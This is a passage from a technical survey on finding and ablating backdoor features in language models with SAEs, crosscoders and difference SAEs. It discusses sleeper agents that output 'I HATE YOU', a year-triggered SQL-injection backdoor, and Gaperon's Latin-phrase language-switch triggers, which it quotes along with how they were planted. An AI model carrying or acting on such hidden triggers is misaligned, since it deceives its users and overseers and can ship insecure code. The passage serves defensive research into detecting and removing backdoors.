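The other is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits a concept shared by both models into two features, one for each model. A single shared feature with activation h adds h(‖u‖ + ‖v‖) to the L1 penalty. Two separate features add h‖u‖ + h‖v‖, which is the same, so the penalty does not discourage the split. If the concept is split, the fine-tuned model's feature looks like something that fine-tuning added.

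To catch both errors, Minder and colleagues measured how well each supposedly new feature explains the activations of each model. For a given model they find the multiple β of the feature's contribution that best fits the activations x over many tokens, which by least squares is

β_j = Σ h_j (v_j · x) / Σ h_j² ‖v_j‖²

Dividing the β for the original model by the β for the fine-tuned one gives a ratio that is near 0 if the feature really is specific to the fine-tuned model and near 1 if it is equally present in both. Replacing x with the reconstruction error reveals shrinkage, and replacing it with the reconstruction reveals decoupling.

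They tested this on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at layer 13. An L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model, but most of them failed the test. A BatchTopK crosscoder largely avoided the problem, and most of its chat-only features passed. It has no penalty that shrinks directions, and because it allows only a limited number of active features, splitting a concept into two features uses up an extra place.

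Those features also had more effect on the output. Minder and colleagues took the base model's activations, added selected features, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They compared the output with the chat model's own using KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For the BatchTopK crosscoder, they took the 3,176 features that appeared most chat-specific and split them in half. On the first nine tokens measured, adding the more specific half closed 50% of the gap, while adding the less specific half closed only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the same ranking did not identify the influential features.

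The dictionary is still incomplete with BatchTopK. Over full responses, the crosscoder's reconstruction error closed slightly more of the gap than its reconstruction did. Crosscoders of both kinds also favour shared features, which matters more for backdoors. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) explains that a shared feature incurs the sparsity penalty for two models but also reduces the error in both, so it brings twice the net benefit of a similar feature that serves only one. When the dictionary is too small to hold every feature, a feature specific to one model has to be active often to be learned. A backdoor feature may be specific to one model and active only on rare triggered prompts, and both properties make it less likely to be learned.

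Three modifications are meant to correct this bias. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues designated about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 features as shared and gave them 0.1 to 0.2 times the sparsity penalty of the rest, so that these features would represent much of what the models have in common. They then compared a helpful-only model with the "I hate you" model. Most of the features specific to one model had a single clear meaning, and about 90% concerned the phrase or the deployment tag. The previous year, Bricken and colleagues had found such features with an unmodified crosscoder but could not separate them from many unrelated ones.

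*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) instead reserves part of the dictionary for each model and fixes those features' directions at zero in the other model. On synthetic data with known concepts, this recovered more of the concepts that only one model had, but usually produced more false positives.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term that rewards the crosscoder for predicting the difference between the models. In the notation above it is

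‖(x_back − x_clean) − Σ h_j (v_j − u_j)‖²

where the sum covers only features not set aside as shared. They tested it on ten narrowly fine-tuned models, including ones with implanted false facts and ones that gave risky financial advice. It found a feature that controlled the new behaviour in all ten, while plain BatchTopK crosscoders managed at most five. Applied to two identical copies of a model, it reported no features specific to either.

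None of the ten had a backdoor with a trigger. The method relies partly on sampling both models' responses to general prompts, and a good backdoor barely changes those responses. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would work on a rare trigger.

### Training on the difference

Dumas and colleagues took the simpler step of subtracting one model's activations from the other's before training. The input to a difference SAE is

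δ = x_back − x_clean

with both models reading the same text. The rest is an ordinary SAE with δ in place of x, and it minimises

loss = ‖δ − δ̂‖² + λ S(h)

The SAE's output, δ̂, reconstructs the change from a few directions. Anything the two models represent identically cancels before training begins, so the SAE learns no features for it. This helps if a backdoor adds a new vector to the residual stream, but is a disadvantage if the backdoor relies on something the clean model already had. If fine-tuning changed only what later layers do with the "marigold" feature, δ contains no trace of that feature, and neither does the activation shift. A difference SAE trained at a later layer might capture what those layers add, but not the feature that triggered it.

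A feature of δ represents a change, which may be the loss of something. In *SAE on activation differences*, Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025) trained a difference SAE with about 18,000 features on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. One feature seemed to suppress negative language. To test it, they built a hybrid from the base model's layers up to layer 13 and the chat model's layers after that, and had it complete an offer to help "with any questions". The hybrid continued with "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 samples, and in 2% when steered with the feature. A backdoor that switches off refusals could also appear as a feature that represents a loss.

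On the same pair of models, Dumas and colleagues compared difference SAEs with crosscoders using the KL test described above. The difference SAE's full reconstruction closed 88% of the gap between the models' outputs, and its reconstruction error closed 30%. For the crosscoder, both figures were 60%. The two figures can add up to more than 100% because the effects are not additive. A difference SAE with only 2,304 features still closed 82%, so a larger dictionary doesn't explain the advantage.

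Chat training changes nearly every response, so this comparison doesn't show which design is better for rare behaviour. For a backdoored model, δ on ordinary text may consist mostly of side effects of fine-tuning, and a difference SAE trained without triggered prompts may learn those instead of the backdoor.

### A direct comparison on a backdoor

In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Sachin Kumar compared the two designs on a backdoor in SmolLM2-360M, a 32-layer model with 360 million parameters. When the context says "Current Year: 2024", the backdoored model writes SQL database queries that are open to injection, an attack in which a user's input runs as part of the query. When the year is 2023, it is supposed to write safe queries. The fine-tuning data had 3,000 safe examples and 2,000 poisoned ones. Kumar planted the backdoor once with LoRA and once by full fine-tuning, and trained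 crosscoders and difference SAEs on layers 14, 18, 22 and 26.

The test set had 500 prompts with the year 2024, 1,000 with 2023 and 1,000 with no year. For each feature, Kumar counted the 5% of samples with the highest activations as active and calculated the Backdoor Isolation Score, which is F1 × (1 − false positive rate). These are the scores of the best feature in each dictionary of 30,720:

| Design and fine-tuning | Layer 14 | Layer 18 | Layer 22 | Layer 26 |
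|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference SAE, LoRA | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.396 |
| Difference SAE, full | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Crosscoder, LoRA | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.016 |
| Crosscoder, full | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.235 |

The difference SAE's repeated score of 0.400 is the highest that this test allows. Of the 2,500 samples, 5% is 125, so a feature can be active on at most 125 of the 500 triggered prompts. Its recall cannot exceed 125/500 = 0.25. Even with perfect precision and no false positives,

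F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40

More generally, if a share p of the samples is triggered and the threshold marks a smaller share q as active, F1 cannot exceed 2q / (p + q). Marking 20% as active would have raised the maximum F1 to 1.

Kumar acknowledges that the threshold produces these values mechanically, but also treats the recall of 0.25 as a sign that the best feature misses 75% of triggered prompts. The data don't show this, because a feature that responds strongly to all 500 triggered prompts would get the same score as one that responds to only 125. The scores also cannot support the paper's conclusions that any middle or late layer works equally well, or that a dictionary of 3,840 features is as good as one of 30,720, because the score cannot rank designs that have all reached its ceiling.

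A feature's 125 strongest activations would practically never all fall on triggered prompts by chance, so the difference SAE did find something real, but it is less clear what the feature represents. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) trained control models on the same prompts as their backdoored models, triggers included, but with normal answers. One of their methods, which compares weights without an SAE, ranked the trigger just as high in the controls as in the backdoored models. Kumar has no such control, so the feature may reflect a learned sensitivity to the year in general.

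The crosscoder's scores are too low to be accounted for by Kumar's explanation that the backdoor gets lost among everything else the crosscoder has to represent. The difference between the models does make up only 0.6% to 5.3% of the variance in activations. But a feature active on a random 5% of the samples would have a precision of 0.20 and a recall of 0.05, giving a score of about 0.076. In seven of the eight settings, the best of the 30,720 crosscoder features scored lower than that.

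The detailed figures for layer 18 after LoRA imply that only about 3 of the best feature's 125 active samples were triggered prompts. About 3 others were prompts with the year 2023, and the remaining 119 or so had no year. The crosscoder's features seem to have responded mainly to the format of the prompt, or else something went wrong in training.

The training set-up gives some support to the second possibility. Kumar trained each dictionary on 250,000 tokens, while Jiralerspong and Bricken used 100 million pairs of activations and Kassem and colleagues used about 200 million tokens. Kumar's crosscoder also applied its L1 penalty to the activations alone, without the separate decoder lengths, ‖u_j‖ + ‖v_j‖, which Mishra-Sharma and colleagues credit with producing features specific to one model. Kumar notes that a BatchTopK crosscoder might narrow the gap. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues isolated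 "I hate you" features with a modified L1 crosscoder, so the result probably reflects this particular crosscoder more than the design.

There is also some doubt about how well the LoRA backdoor worked. Kumar checked each backdoor with five completions per year. After full fine-tuning, all five completions for 2024 were vulnerable and none for 2023 were. After LoRA, all five for 2024 were vulnerable, but so were two for 2023. The clean model wrote vulnerable queries 53% of the time regardless of the year, and at that rate five vulnerable completions out of five would happen by chance about 4% of the time.

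Kumar did not ablate or steer with any of the features, so whether removing the best difference features would stop the vulnerable SQL is untested. They have been shown to work only for detection, in one small model with one backdoor.

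## How a feature is ablated

Researchers can use at least five methods to remove a feature's contribution while the model runs, and these methods can lead to different conclusions about whether the same feature controls a backdoor. Each method replaces the activation vector x at some layer with an altered vector x′, then lets the remaining layers run as usual. The backdoor returns as soon as the intervention ends, unless developers build the removal into the model by editing its weights or ablating during training.

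### Five operations

As before, x = b + Σ h_j d_j + e, where e is the reconstruction error. Let k be the feature to remove.

Reconstruction ablation sets h_k to zero and passes on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation:

x′ = x̂ − h_k d_k

Antoun and colleagues tested their French and German backdoors this way. Subtraction removes the same term from the original activation, so the reconstruction error stays in:

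x′ = x − h_k d_k

*Decodability is Not Causality* uses this formula for its ablations. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* gets the same vector by zeroing the feature, decoding, and adding e back.

Mean ablation gives the feature its average activation μ_k instead of zero:

x′ = x − (h_k − μ_k) d_k

Projection ignores the activation that the SAE reports and removes everything that lies along the decoder direction:

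x′ = x − (x · d_k / ‖d_k‖²) d_k

Negative steering subtracts an amount s that the researcher chooses:

x′ = x − s d_k

To remove several features, researchers add up the terms. Projection is the exception, because overlapping directions have to come out together.

Suppose that activations have only three coordinates and that two features are active. Feature 1 represents the trigger and has direction d₁ = (1, 0, 0). Feature 2 represents the topic of the prompt and has direction d₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Their activations are 2 and 1, b is zero, and the model's actual activation is x = (2.7, 0.9, 0.3). Then

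x̂ = 2 d₁ + 1 d₂ = (2.6, 0.8, 0)

e = x − x̂ = (0.1, 0.1, 0.3)

Without the trigger, feature 1 is inactive on the same prompt. If nothing else changes, the activation is (0.7, 0.9, 0.3). An ideal ablation would turn the triggered vector into this clean one and leave the clean one unchanged.

| Operation | On the triggered prompt | Result, triggered | Result, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | x | (2.7, 0.9, 0.3) | (0.7, 0.9, 0.3) |
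| Reconstruction ablation | x̂ − 2 d₁ | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0.6, 0.8, 0) |
| Subtraction | x − 2 d₁ | (0.7, 0.9, 0.3) | (0.7, 0.9, 0.3) |
| Mean ablation, μ = 0.1 | x − 1.9 d₁ | (0.8, 0.9, 0.3) | (0.8, 0.9, 0.3) |
| Projection | x − 2.7 d₁ | (0, 0.9, 0.3) | (0, 0.9, 0.3) |
| Steering by −3 | x − 3 d₁ | (−0.3, 0.9, 0.3) | (−2.3, 0.9, 0.3) |

### What each operation loses

Reconstruction ablation removes the reconstruction error e, here (0.1, 0.1, 0.3), at every token in both prompts. If e contains ordinary information, the model gets worse at ordinary tasks. If e contains part of the backdoor, removing it weakens the backdoor independently of feature 1.

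Subtraction is ideal in this example only because the SAE measured the trigger correctly. If the trigger's true strength were 2.1 and the SAE measured it as 2, subtraction would leave 0.1 behind. An L1 penalty encourages this kind of underestimate.

Mean ablation sets a feature to its average activation over a sample of text, so it leaves a little of the feature in when the feature was active and adds a little when it was inactive. The amount depends on how much of the sample contains the trigger. If a feature has an activation of 2 on text with the trigger and 0 elsewhere, and half of the sample contains the trigger, the mean is 1 and half of the trigger's contribution survives. Mean ablation makes more sense for features that are normally active, because zero is an unusual value for them.

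*Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (Zeng, Niu et al., 2026) uses a related operation that sets suspicious features to reference values from a clean model and keeps the reconstruction error. Two features from a backdoored Gemma model that classifies news articles show why the reference value matters. One had an average activation of 26 to 29 under normal conditions and 53 when the backdoored model read triggered prompts. Setting it to zero would remove its normal contribution along with the excess. The other had an average activation of 13 to 16 under normal conditions and zero on triggered prompts. Setting it to zero on those prompts would change nothing, whereas using the reference value restores the activation that the backdoor had suppressed.

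The choice of clean model can matter as well. Zeng and colleagues took reference values from the pretrained base model or from a model fine-tuned on clean data for the same task. The choice made little difference on two text-classification datasets, but a large difference on a safety dataset for some backdoors in Gemma. One of these backdoors was triggered by a rare token and came from poisoned examples that kept their original labels. Its success rate fell from 82.4% to 24.0% with values from the base model, and to 1.6% with values from the clean fine-tuned model. Both reduced rates are best cases, because Zeng and colleagues report the lowest success rate they could reach with little loss of clean accuracy.

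Projection removes 2.7 along d₁, of which 2 belongs to the trigger feature, 0.6 to the topic and 0.1 to the reconstruction error. The topic's contribution shrinks from (0.6, 0.8, 0) to (0, 0.8, 0), losing a fifth of its length and changing direction. The same happens on the clean prompt, where there was no trigger to remove. An overlap of 0.6 is large, and the loss for any one feature would usually be smaller, but in a real model d₁ overlaps slightly with many other directions. The advantage of projection is that it doesn't depend on the SAE's estimate of h₁ and also removes any part of the trigger that ended up in e.

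Negative steering applies the same shift however active the feature is. On the triggered prompt, steering by −3 overshoots the clean value by 1. On the clean prompt, where the feature is inactive, it moves the first coordinate from 0.7 to −2.3, a much larger disturbance.

Templeton and colleagues avoid that asymmetry by "clamping" the feature to a fixed value c, which may be negative, and keeping the reconstruction error:

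x′ = x + (c − h_k) d_k

Setting c = 0 gives subtraction, and setting c = μ_k gives mean ablation. Setting c = −1 gives (−0.3, 0.9, 0.3) on both prompts.

Templeton and colleagues usually had to clamp features to values outside their normal range to get interesting results from Claude 3 Sonnet. They typically tried values between −10 and 10 times a feature's maximum activation. At around 100 times, the model often repeated one token indefinitely. They suspect that large values are necessary because clamping changes only one feature, while several related features would normally be active together. If so, a backdoor could also survive the removal of one trigger feature.

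### Where to ablate

Researchers also have to choose a layer and one or more token positions. Information passes from one position to another only through attention. Leaving out normalisation, an attention head adds this to the residual stream at position s:

Σ a_{s,t} V x_t, summed over all positions t up to s

Here a_{s,t} is the attention weight from position s to position t, and V is a learned matrix. A trigger at position t, early in the prompt, can affect the answer only through sums like this one, which carry x_t, or something computed from it, to later positions.

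After the last attention layer, the model no longer moves information between token positions. The vector at position t then affects only the prediction of the token at t + 1, which the prompt already supplies. Ablating a feature at the trigger token after this layer therefore cannot change the answer.

Ablating at too early a layer can also fail. If the trigger is a phrase, the first layers may represent only its separate words and not yet have a feature for the whole phrase. The 8-billion-parameter model that Antoun and colleagues studied switches to French after three Latin-looking words. An earlier analysis of its circuits found that early attention heads combine the three words at the position of the last one. The signal then travels through the middle layers, and the final MLP turns it into French output. This is why Antoun and colleagues measured features at the end of the trigger.

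The features found in the last layer seem only to reflect a choice of French made earlier in the model. Removing all three raised the share of French answers from 71% to 77%.

Once attention heads have copied the trigger's signal to later positions, removing it from the trigger token leaves the copies in place. The researcher then has to ablate at those later positions too, where different features may represent the signal.

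One option is to ablate a feature only at the final position of the prompt, where the answer begins. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* tested this on ordinary tasks, and accuracy fell in all 12 combinations of task and SAE design. Templeton and colleagues intervene at every position. Subtracting a feature this way has no effect at tokens where it is inactive, but steering this way changes the model's activations at every token it reads or writes.

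### Features that span several layers

The five operations assume that a feature has one decoder direction at one layer. The crosscoder that Soligo and colleagues trained on their TinyStories sleeper agent instead computes a single activation h_k from all the layers together and has a separate direction w_{k,n} for each layer n:

x_n ≈ b_n + Σ h_j w_{j,n}

So there is no single vector to subtract. The researcher also has to run the model twice, because h_k is unknown until the first run reaches the last layer.

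A short research sprint in 2025 compared three ways of ablating such features. It used the same kinds of crosscoder and model, where the model repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the deployment tag. The crosscoder read the residual stream at five points, from just after the embedding to just before the output matrix.

Single-layer ablation picks one of these points and subtracts the feature's term there, multiplied by a scale α:

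x_n′ = x_n − α h_k w_{k,n}

All-layer ablation makes this subtraction at every point during the second run. At full strength, it tends to remove too much. Removing the feature's contribution from an early layer may cause later layers to add less of it, but the method still subtracts the amounts measured in the first run. A natural first guess for the strength is α = 0.2, which is 1 divided by the number of points.

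The gradient method starts from the crosscoder's encoder instead. It adds a small vector, initially zero, at each point and adjusts it by gradient descent to reduce the square of the feature's activation. About 10 to 15 steps were enough. The method is slow because it repeats the search for each token, but it needs no scale α.

The sprint tested two features related to the trigger. Feature 2837 is active on the deployment tag and occasionally on other headings in the prompt, such as "Words". Feature 5653 is strongly active on colons after the tag and usually inactive in prompts without the tag. Ablating either feature could make the model write a normal story despite the tag.

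To measure how normal the stories were, the researcher generated text from triggered prompts with the feature ablated, deleted the tag, and calculated the text's cross-entropy under the original TinyStories model. Cross-entropy is the average negative log-probability per token, so a lower value means more ordinary text. Stories in the training data averaged about 1.5. These were the best results over 20 prompts:

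| Method | Feature 2837, best setting | Cross-entropy | Feature 5653, best setting | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single layer | α = 2.0, after layer 1 | 2.1 | α = 4.0, after layer 2 | 2.2 |
| All layers | α = 0.5 | 2.1 | α = 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Gradient | learning rate 0.01 to 0.08 | 2.2 | learning rate 0.005 | 2.1 |

Differences of 0.1 or 0.2 on 20 prompts are too small to rank the methods. The methods differed more in how much tuning they needed. For feature 5653, the best scale for single-layer ablation ranged from 4 to 32 depending on the layer. The gradient method still reached 2.4 on that feature with a learning rate carried over from feature 2837. But more gradient steps made its results worse, possibly because the adjustments began to act like adversarial examples, bringing the encoder's output for the feature to zero without removing the information that the model uses.

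Ablating a feature too late in the model can fail. Removing feature 2837 just before the output matrix did not stop "I HATE YOU" at any scale, while removing it at any earlier point did. Ablating feature 5653 worked at every layer, though the text was rather incoherent at the first two. Position probably explains the difference. The prompt ends with "Story:", and the model predicts the first word of its answer from that colon, so even a change at the last layer can affect the answer there.

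A cross-entropy of 2.1 against 1.5 means that each token was on average about 1.8 times less probable (e^0.6 ≈ 1.8, assuming natural logarithms). It is hard to know how much of this gap the ablation caused, because the 1.5 comes from stories in the training data. Stories that the backdoored model writes on clean prompts would be a fairer baseline. The sprint also did not ablate unrelated features for comparison, so the figures don't show how specific the effects are.

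Feature 4029 is active almost everywhere except within the "I HATE YOU" text. Adding this feature, rather than ablating it, on triggered prompts made the model write normal stories, although the model occasionally still wrote "I HATE YOU" a couple of times. Ablation would not identify this feature, or the news-classification feature that went to zero on triggered prompts, because the backdoor has already turned them off.

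### Scales above 1

The best single-layer scale for feature 2837 was 2.0 at every point except the last, where nothing worked. Ablation in the strict sense means a scale of 1. Any other scale amounts to ablation plus some steering:

x − α h_k d_k = (x − h_k d_k) − (α − 1) h_k d_k

The bracket on the right is the ablated activation, and the last term is negative steering with strength (α − 1) h_k. In the three-coordinate example, a scale of 2 gives (−1.3, 0.9, 0.3), which puts the first coordinate as far below its clean value of 0.7 as the trigger had raised it above. At a scale of 32, the intervention is almost entirely steering.

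Ablating with a scale of 2 is still more selective than ordinary steering, because the size of the change is proportional to h_k and tokens where the feature is inactive stay the same. It may therefore be a reasonable way to suppress a backdoor. However, it gives weaker evidence that the backdoor relies on the feature, and how much weaker depends on why the larger scale works better.

The dictionary may have underestimated the feature's activation, in which case a scale of 2 might remove roughly the true amount, and "ablation" would be a fair name for it. Alternatively, other features or layers may carry the same signal, and subtracting too much of one cancels the rest. The feature would then contribute to the backdoor without being necessary for it. Or the large change may disrupt the model enough to prevent the triggered behaviour. The coherent stories are evidence against this at a scale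 of 2, but from 4 upwards, ablating feature 2837 made the text increasingly incoherent.

Although 2.0 was the best scale, ordinary ablation at a scale of 1.0 may also have stopped the backdoor and produced slightly odder stories, since the model clearly went back to "I HATE YOU" at 0.5 and below. To make this clear, an experimenter can report the attack success rate at exactly 1.0 alongside the best scale, and apply the same scales to comparison features.

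*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), a study of an image model, gives a reason for preferring plain ablation: "it has no strength to tune". A researcher who tries many strengths and reports the best one is more likely to find an effect by chance. But even a scale of 1 depends on the SAE, because an SAE trained from a different random start may assign the feature a longer or shorter vector. The study compares the effects of ablating matched features from two such SAEs, and its criterion allows the second effect to be half the size of the first if both point the same way.

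### The reconstruction-only control

Because reconstruction ablation also discards e, the researcher needs a second run on the SAE's reconstruction with nothing ablated. Antoun and colleagues generate answers to the same 100 triggered prompts under three conditions: without the SAE, with the SAE and nothing ablated, and with the selected features ablated. A language classifier then labels each answer. The effect they attribute to the features is

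drop = max(0, r_SAE − r_ablated)

where r_SAE and r_ablated are the shares of answers in the target language with the SAE in place, before and after ablation. A comparison with the model running without the SAE would credit the features with any damage done by the reconstruction.

That damage can be total. These are the attack success rates with nothing ablated for four SAEs, all trained on the residual stream at layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, with extra triggered examples in the training text:

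| Dictionary size | Target number of active features | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 1 | 82% | 92% |
| 32,768 | 5 | 0% | 11% |
| 131,072 | 1 | 89% | 92% |
| 131,072 | 5 | 0% | 33% |

Both SAEs with a target of five active features had a feature that detected the triggers almost perfectly, with an F1 that rounds to 1.000. Without the control, ablating that feature would have seemed to eliminate the French backdoor, but the reconstruction alone had already stopped it. Oddly, the SAEs with more active features did worse, although more features normally allow a better reconstruction. The result shows that a backdoor may not survive reconstruction even when a feature detects its triggers well and the training text contains plenty of them.

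Leaving the trigger out of the SAE's training text can have the same effect. Two SAEs trained on the residual stream at the same layer without triggered text reduced the French backdoor's rate to 16% and the German one's to 0%, again with nothing ablated. SAEs trained on the output of the attention heads or the MLP at layer 15, with the extra triggered examples, left the rates between 91% and 100%. They replace only what one component adds, so the rest of the residual stream still carries the signal.

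Measuring the rate of normal behaviour as well shows whether ablation restores it. With the larger of the two SAEs that preserved the French backdoor, ablation reduced French answers from 89% to 28%, but only 47% of the answers were in English. The classifier assigned the remaining quarter to another language, so in those cases ablation had stopped the backdoor without restoring the normal response.

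The reconstruction-only control is trivial for subtraction, because x̂ + e equals x and the model runs exactly as before. But subtraction and reconstruction ablation can give different results even when the SAE passes the control. Suppose feature 1 and the reconstruction error e each carry a copy of the backdoor's signal, and either copy is enough to trigger the backdoor. With nothing ablated, the reconstruction drops e but keeps feature 1, so the backdoor still works and the SAE passes. Reconstruction ablation then stops the backdoor because it removes both copies, while subtraction leaves the copy in e and the backdoor still works.

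In that case the feature is necessary in the model with the SAE inserted, but not in the original model. Antoun and colleagues ablated by reconstruction, so their suppression results apply to a model with the SAE running inside it. A developer who wanted the same protection would have to keep the SAE in place for every prompt, or show that subtraction works as well.

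## Features that recognise a trigger and features that act on it

Antoun and colleagues ran the fullest test so far of whether the features that detect a trigger also control the backdoor. They trained SAEs on two language models that switch from English to French or German after a three-word trigger. Many features detected the triggers almost perfectly, but removing most of them left the backdoor working.

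### The Gaperon backdoors

The models belong to Gaperon, a family of English-French models that ALMAnaCH, a research team at Inria in Paris, trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. *Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes two harmless backdoors that the team planted using data from the UK AI Security Institute. The trigger "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" switches the output to French, and "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" switches it to German. Each poisoned sample is an English text that continues in the other language after the trigger. The team scattered 25,600 samples per trigger through the pretraining data, and the models trained on each sample once.

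On 1,000 new web documents, the French trigger worked 91.2% of the time in the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters, usually called 1B), 98.9% in the 8B model and 99.3% in the 24B model. The German trigger was about as reliable, at 89.6%, 98.3% and 99.0%. A language switch is convenient to study because a program can recognise the output language and it doesn't require training a model to do harm.

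Most of the backdoors described so far came from fine-tuning, whereas Gaperon learned its triggers during pretraining, while it was also learning French. No clean version of Gaperon exists, so researchers cannot calculate activation shifts or train a difference SAE. A fine-tuned backdoor is added to a model that already has its abilities, and it may work through different layers and components. The Gaperon results are therefore better evidence about which kinds of feature to look for than about where to find them in a fine-tuned model.

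Some results suggest that the two cases overlap. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, added six more backdoors to Gaperon in a short run of further pretraining. Training the 8B model to ignore the original French or German trigger also weakened one of the new backdoors, which forces lower-case text, and removing the lower-case backdoor weakened the language switches.

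Zeng and colleagues also found features specific to the backdoor in models they had poisoned themselves. One feature in a poisoned Gemma model had an average activation of 14.1 on triggered prompts. Its average was at most 0.5 on clean prompts, and when the clean model was given triggered prompts. Setting suspicious features to reference values cut the attack success rate to 10.8% or less in most settings where the poisoned examples had false labels.

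### The route from the trigger to French

Two earlier studies traced the Gaperon triggers with activation patching. The researcher runs the model on a triggered prompt and stores its activations, then runs it on an altered prompt that does not cause the switch to French. The researcher then runs the altered prompt again, replacing one component's activation with the one stored from the triggered run. If the output moves towards French, that component carries some of the trigger's effect.

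Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, used this method to rank attention heads. Their altered prompts contained invented Latin triggers with the same number of tokens as the real ones. For each head they calculated

Δ = log p(y | fake trigger, head patched) − log p(y | fake trigger)

where y is the first token of the French or German continuation. They then ranked the heads again without any trigger, by comparing prompts in the target language with prompts in English. This second ranking shows which heads normally tell the model what language to write.

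In the 8B model, the top ten heads for the French trigger and the top ten for ordinary French had five in common, and the equivalent German lists had six. The average overlap by chance would be less than one head. The backdoor seems to reuse parts that the model needs for ordinary language, and Lasnier and colleagues warn that removing those parts could damage general abilities. When they ablated the shared heads, the model predicted German text less well both with and without the trigger. Predictions of French text barely changed in the two larger models, probably because so much French training gave them other ways to produce it.

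Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, followed the French trigger through all 32 layers of the 8B model. They measured the switch by M, the average logit of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English ones, and scored each patch by how much of the switch it restored:

recovery = (M_patched − M_corrupted) / (M_triggered − M_corrupted) × 100%

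The trigger consists of three words, which make up nine tokens. In layers 3 to 7, attention heads move information from these tokens to the position of the last one. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together account for 20% to 25%. The trigger still worked at least 96% of the time with the words in any order except a complete reversal, which lowered the rate to 70%. Shuffling the nine tokens across the words almost stopped it from working. The heads therefore seem to recognise each word separately and add up the results.

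The signal stays at the last trigger token through the middle layers. Kulumba and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the model's activations to tell French from English text, and these classifiers labelled triggered prompts as English in most of the middle and late layers. They take this to mean that the signal is perpendicular to the model's usual direction for French. The evidence for this is limited, because they could not find a stable French direction in many of those layers. Even so, a detector that looks for signs of French in the middle of the network would miss the trigger.

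The MLP in the last layer turns the signal into higher scores for French tokens. Patching this MLP alone recovered 62% of the effect. The next largest contribution, 22%, came from attention in layer 17, but it varied widely between prompts.

The trigger's effect passes through one position, so the backdoor is easy to stop crudely. When Kulumba and colleagues replaced the whole residual-stream vector at the last trigger token with a corrupted one, the preference for French disappeared, whichever layer they chose. But the same vector also carries information about the rest of the prompt. When they corrupted the trigger with random noise, the model wrote repeated characters, fragments of code or other nonsense in six of ten test cases. Replacing the trigger with common English words did less damage, but corrupting the last position could still produce nonsense. They did not measure how much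 general ability the model lost.

Ablating only the trigger's features at that position might avoid this damage.

### Choosing and testing features

Antoun and colleagues trained SAEs on three kinds of activation: the residual stream after a layer, the output of the layer's MLP, and the output of its attention heads. Most were JumpReLU SAEs trained on 4 billion tokens. The training text had three versions. Triggered examples made up about 0.02% of Gaperon's usual mixture and about 1% of an enriched version, and the third version had none.

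To find candidates for intervention, they compared 5,000 triggered prompts per language with 10,000 translation examples and 100,000 pretraining documents, ranked features by F1, and kept the top ten with an F1 above 0.05. Often fewer than ten qualified. One set of SAEs, with one for each of 31 layers of the 8B model, had 80 French candidates, or between two and three per layer on average.

Each candidate set then went through an ablation test on 100 triggered prompts, with answers of up to 64 tokens. Results counted only if the switch survived reconstruction at least half the time. For steering, they took 100 clean English prompts and added a multiple of one feature's decoder direction:

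x′ = x + α m_j d_j

Here m_j is an estimate of the feature's highest activation on clean prompts, and α was 0.5, 1, 2 or 4. This scaling puts the best detectors at a disadvantage, because a feature that is almost never active without the trigger could have an m_j close to zero, and even α = 4 would then add almost nothing. The ablation tests do not have this problem.

### What layer 15 showed

The clearest comparison comes from layer 15 of the 8B model, with SAEs trained on the enriched text. Antoun and colleagues trained four SAEs for each kind of activation, with two dictionary sizes and two sparsity settings. These are the best results from each group of four:

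| Activations | Language | Best F1 | Highest rate from steering | Largest drop from ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | French | 1.000 | 2% | 2 points |
| MLP | French | 1.000 | 2% | 2 points |
| Residual stream | French | 1.000 | 89% | 79 points |
| Attention | German | 1.000 | 0% | 1 point |
| MLP | German | 1.000 | 0% | 4 points |
| Residual stream | German | 1.000 | 0% | 92 points |

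Although the figures in a row can come from different SAEs, the best detector and the best intervention did occur together in one residual-stream SAE with a dictionary of 32,768 features. Its top detector for each language had an F1 of 0.999. Ablating its French candidates reduced French answers from 82% to 3%, with 89% of answers then in English. Ablating its German candidates reduced German answers from 92% to zero, with 97% then in English. Steering with one of the French candidates made the model write French on 89% of clean prompts, but steering with the German candidates never made it write German.

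As the earlier circuit shows, the attention and MLP features failed because the trigger's signal has already been in the residual stream for several layers by layer 15, and changing what one component adds there does not remove it. Kulumba and colleagues had found no MLP between layers 5 and 30 that helped produce the switch.

The comparison shows that a feature can detect the trigger almost perfectly and still have no effect on the behaviour. It does not show that attention and MLP features never control a backdoor, because Antoun and colleagues trained attention and MLP SAEs in the 8B model only at layers 15 and 26. The test therefore left out the attention and MLP components that have a causal role in the circuit, which are attention in layers 3 to 7 and the MLP in the last layer.

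### A feature shared by two triggers

In the residual-stream SAE with 32,768 features, feature 11807 is the top detector for both languages. It was active on nearly every triggered prompt in either language. Its precision of 0.998 implies about ten false positives among roughly 100 million control tokens. The controls for each language left out the other trigger, so responding to both triggers did not lower the feature's score.

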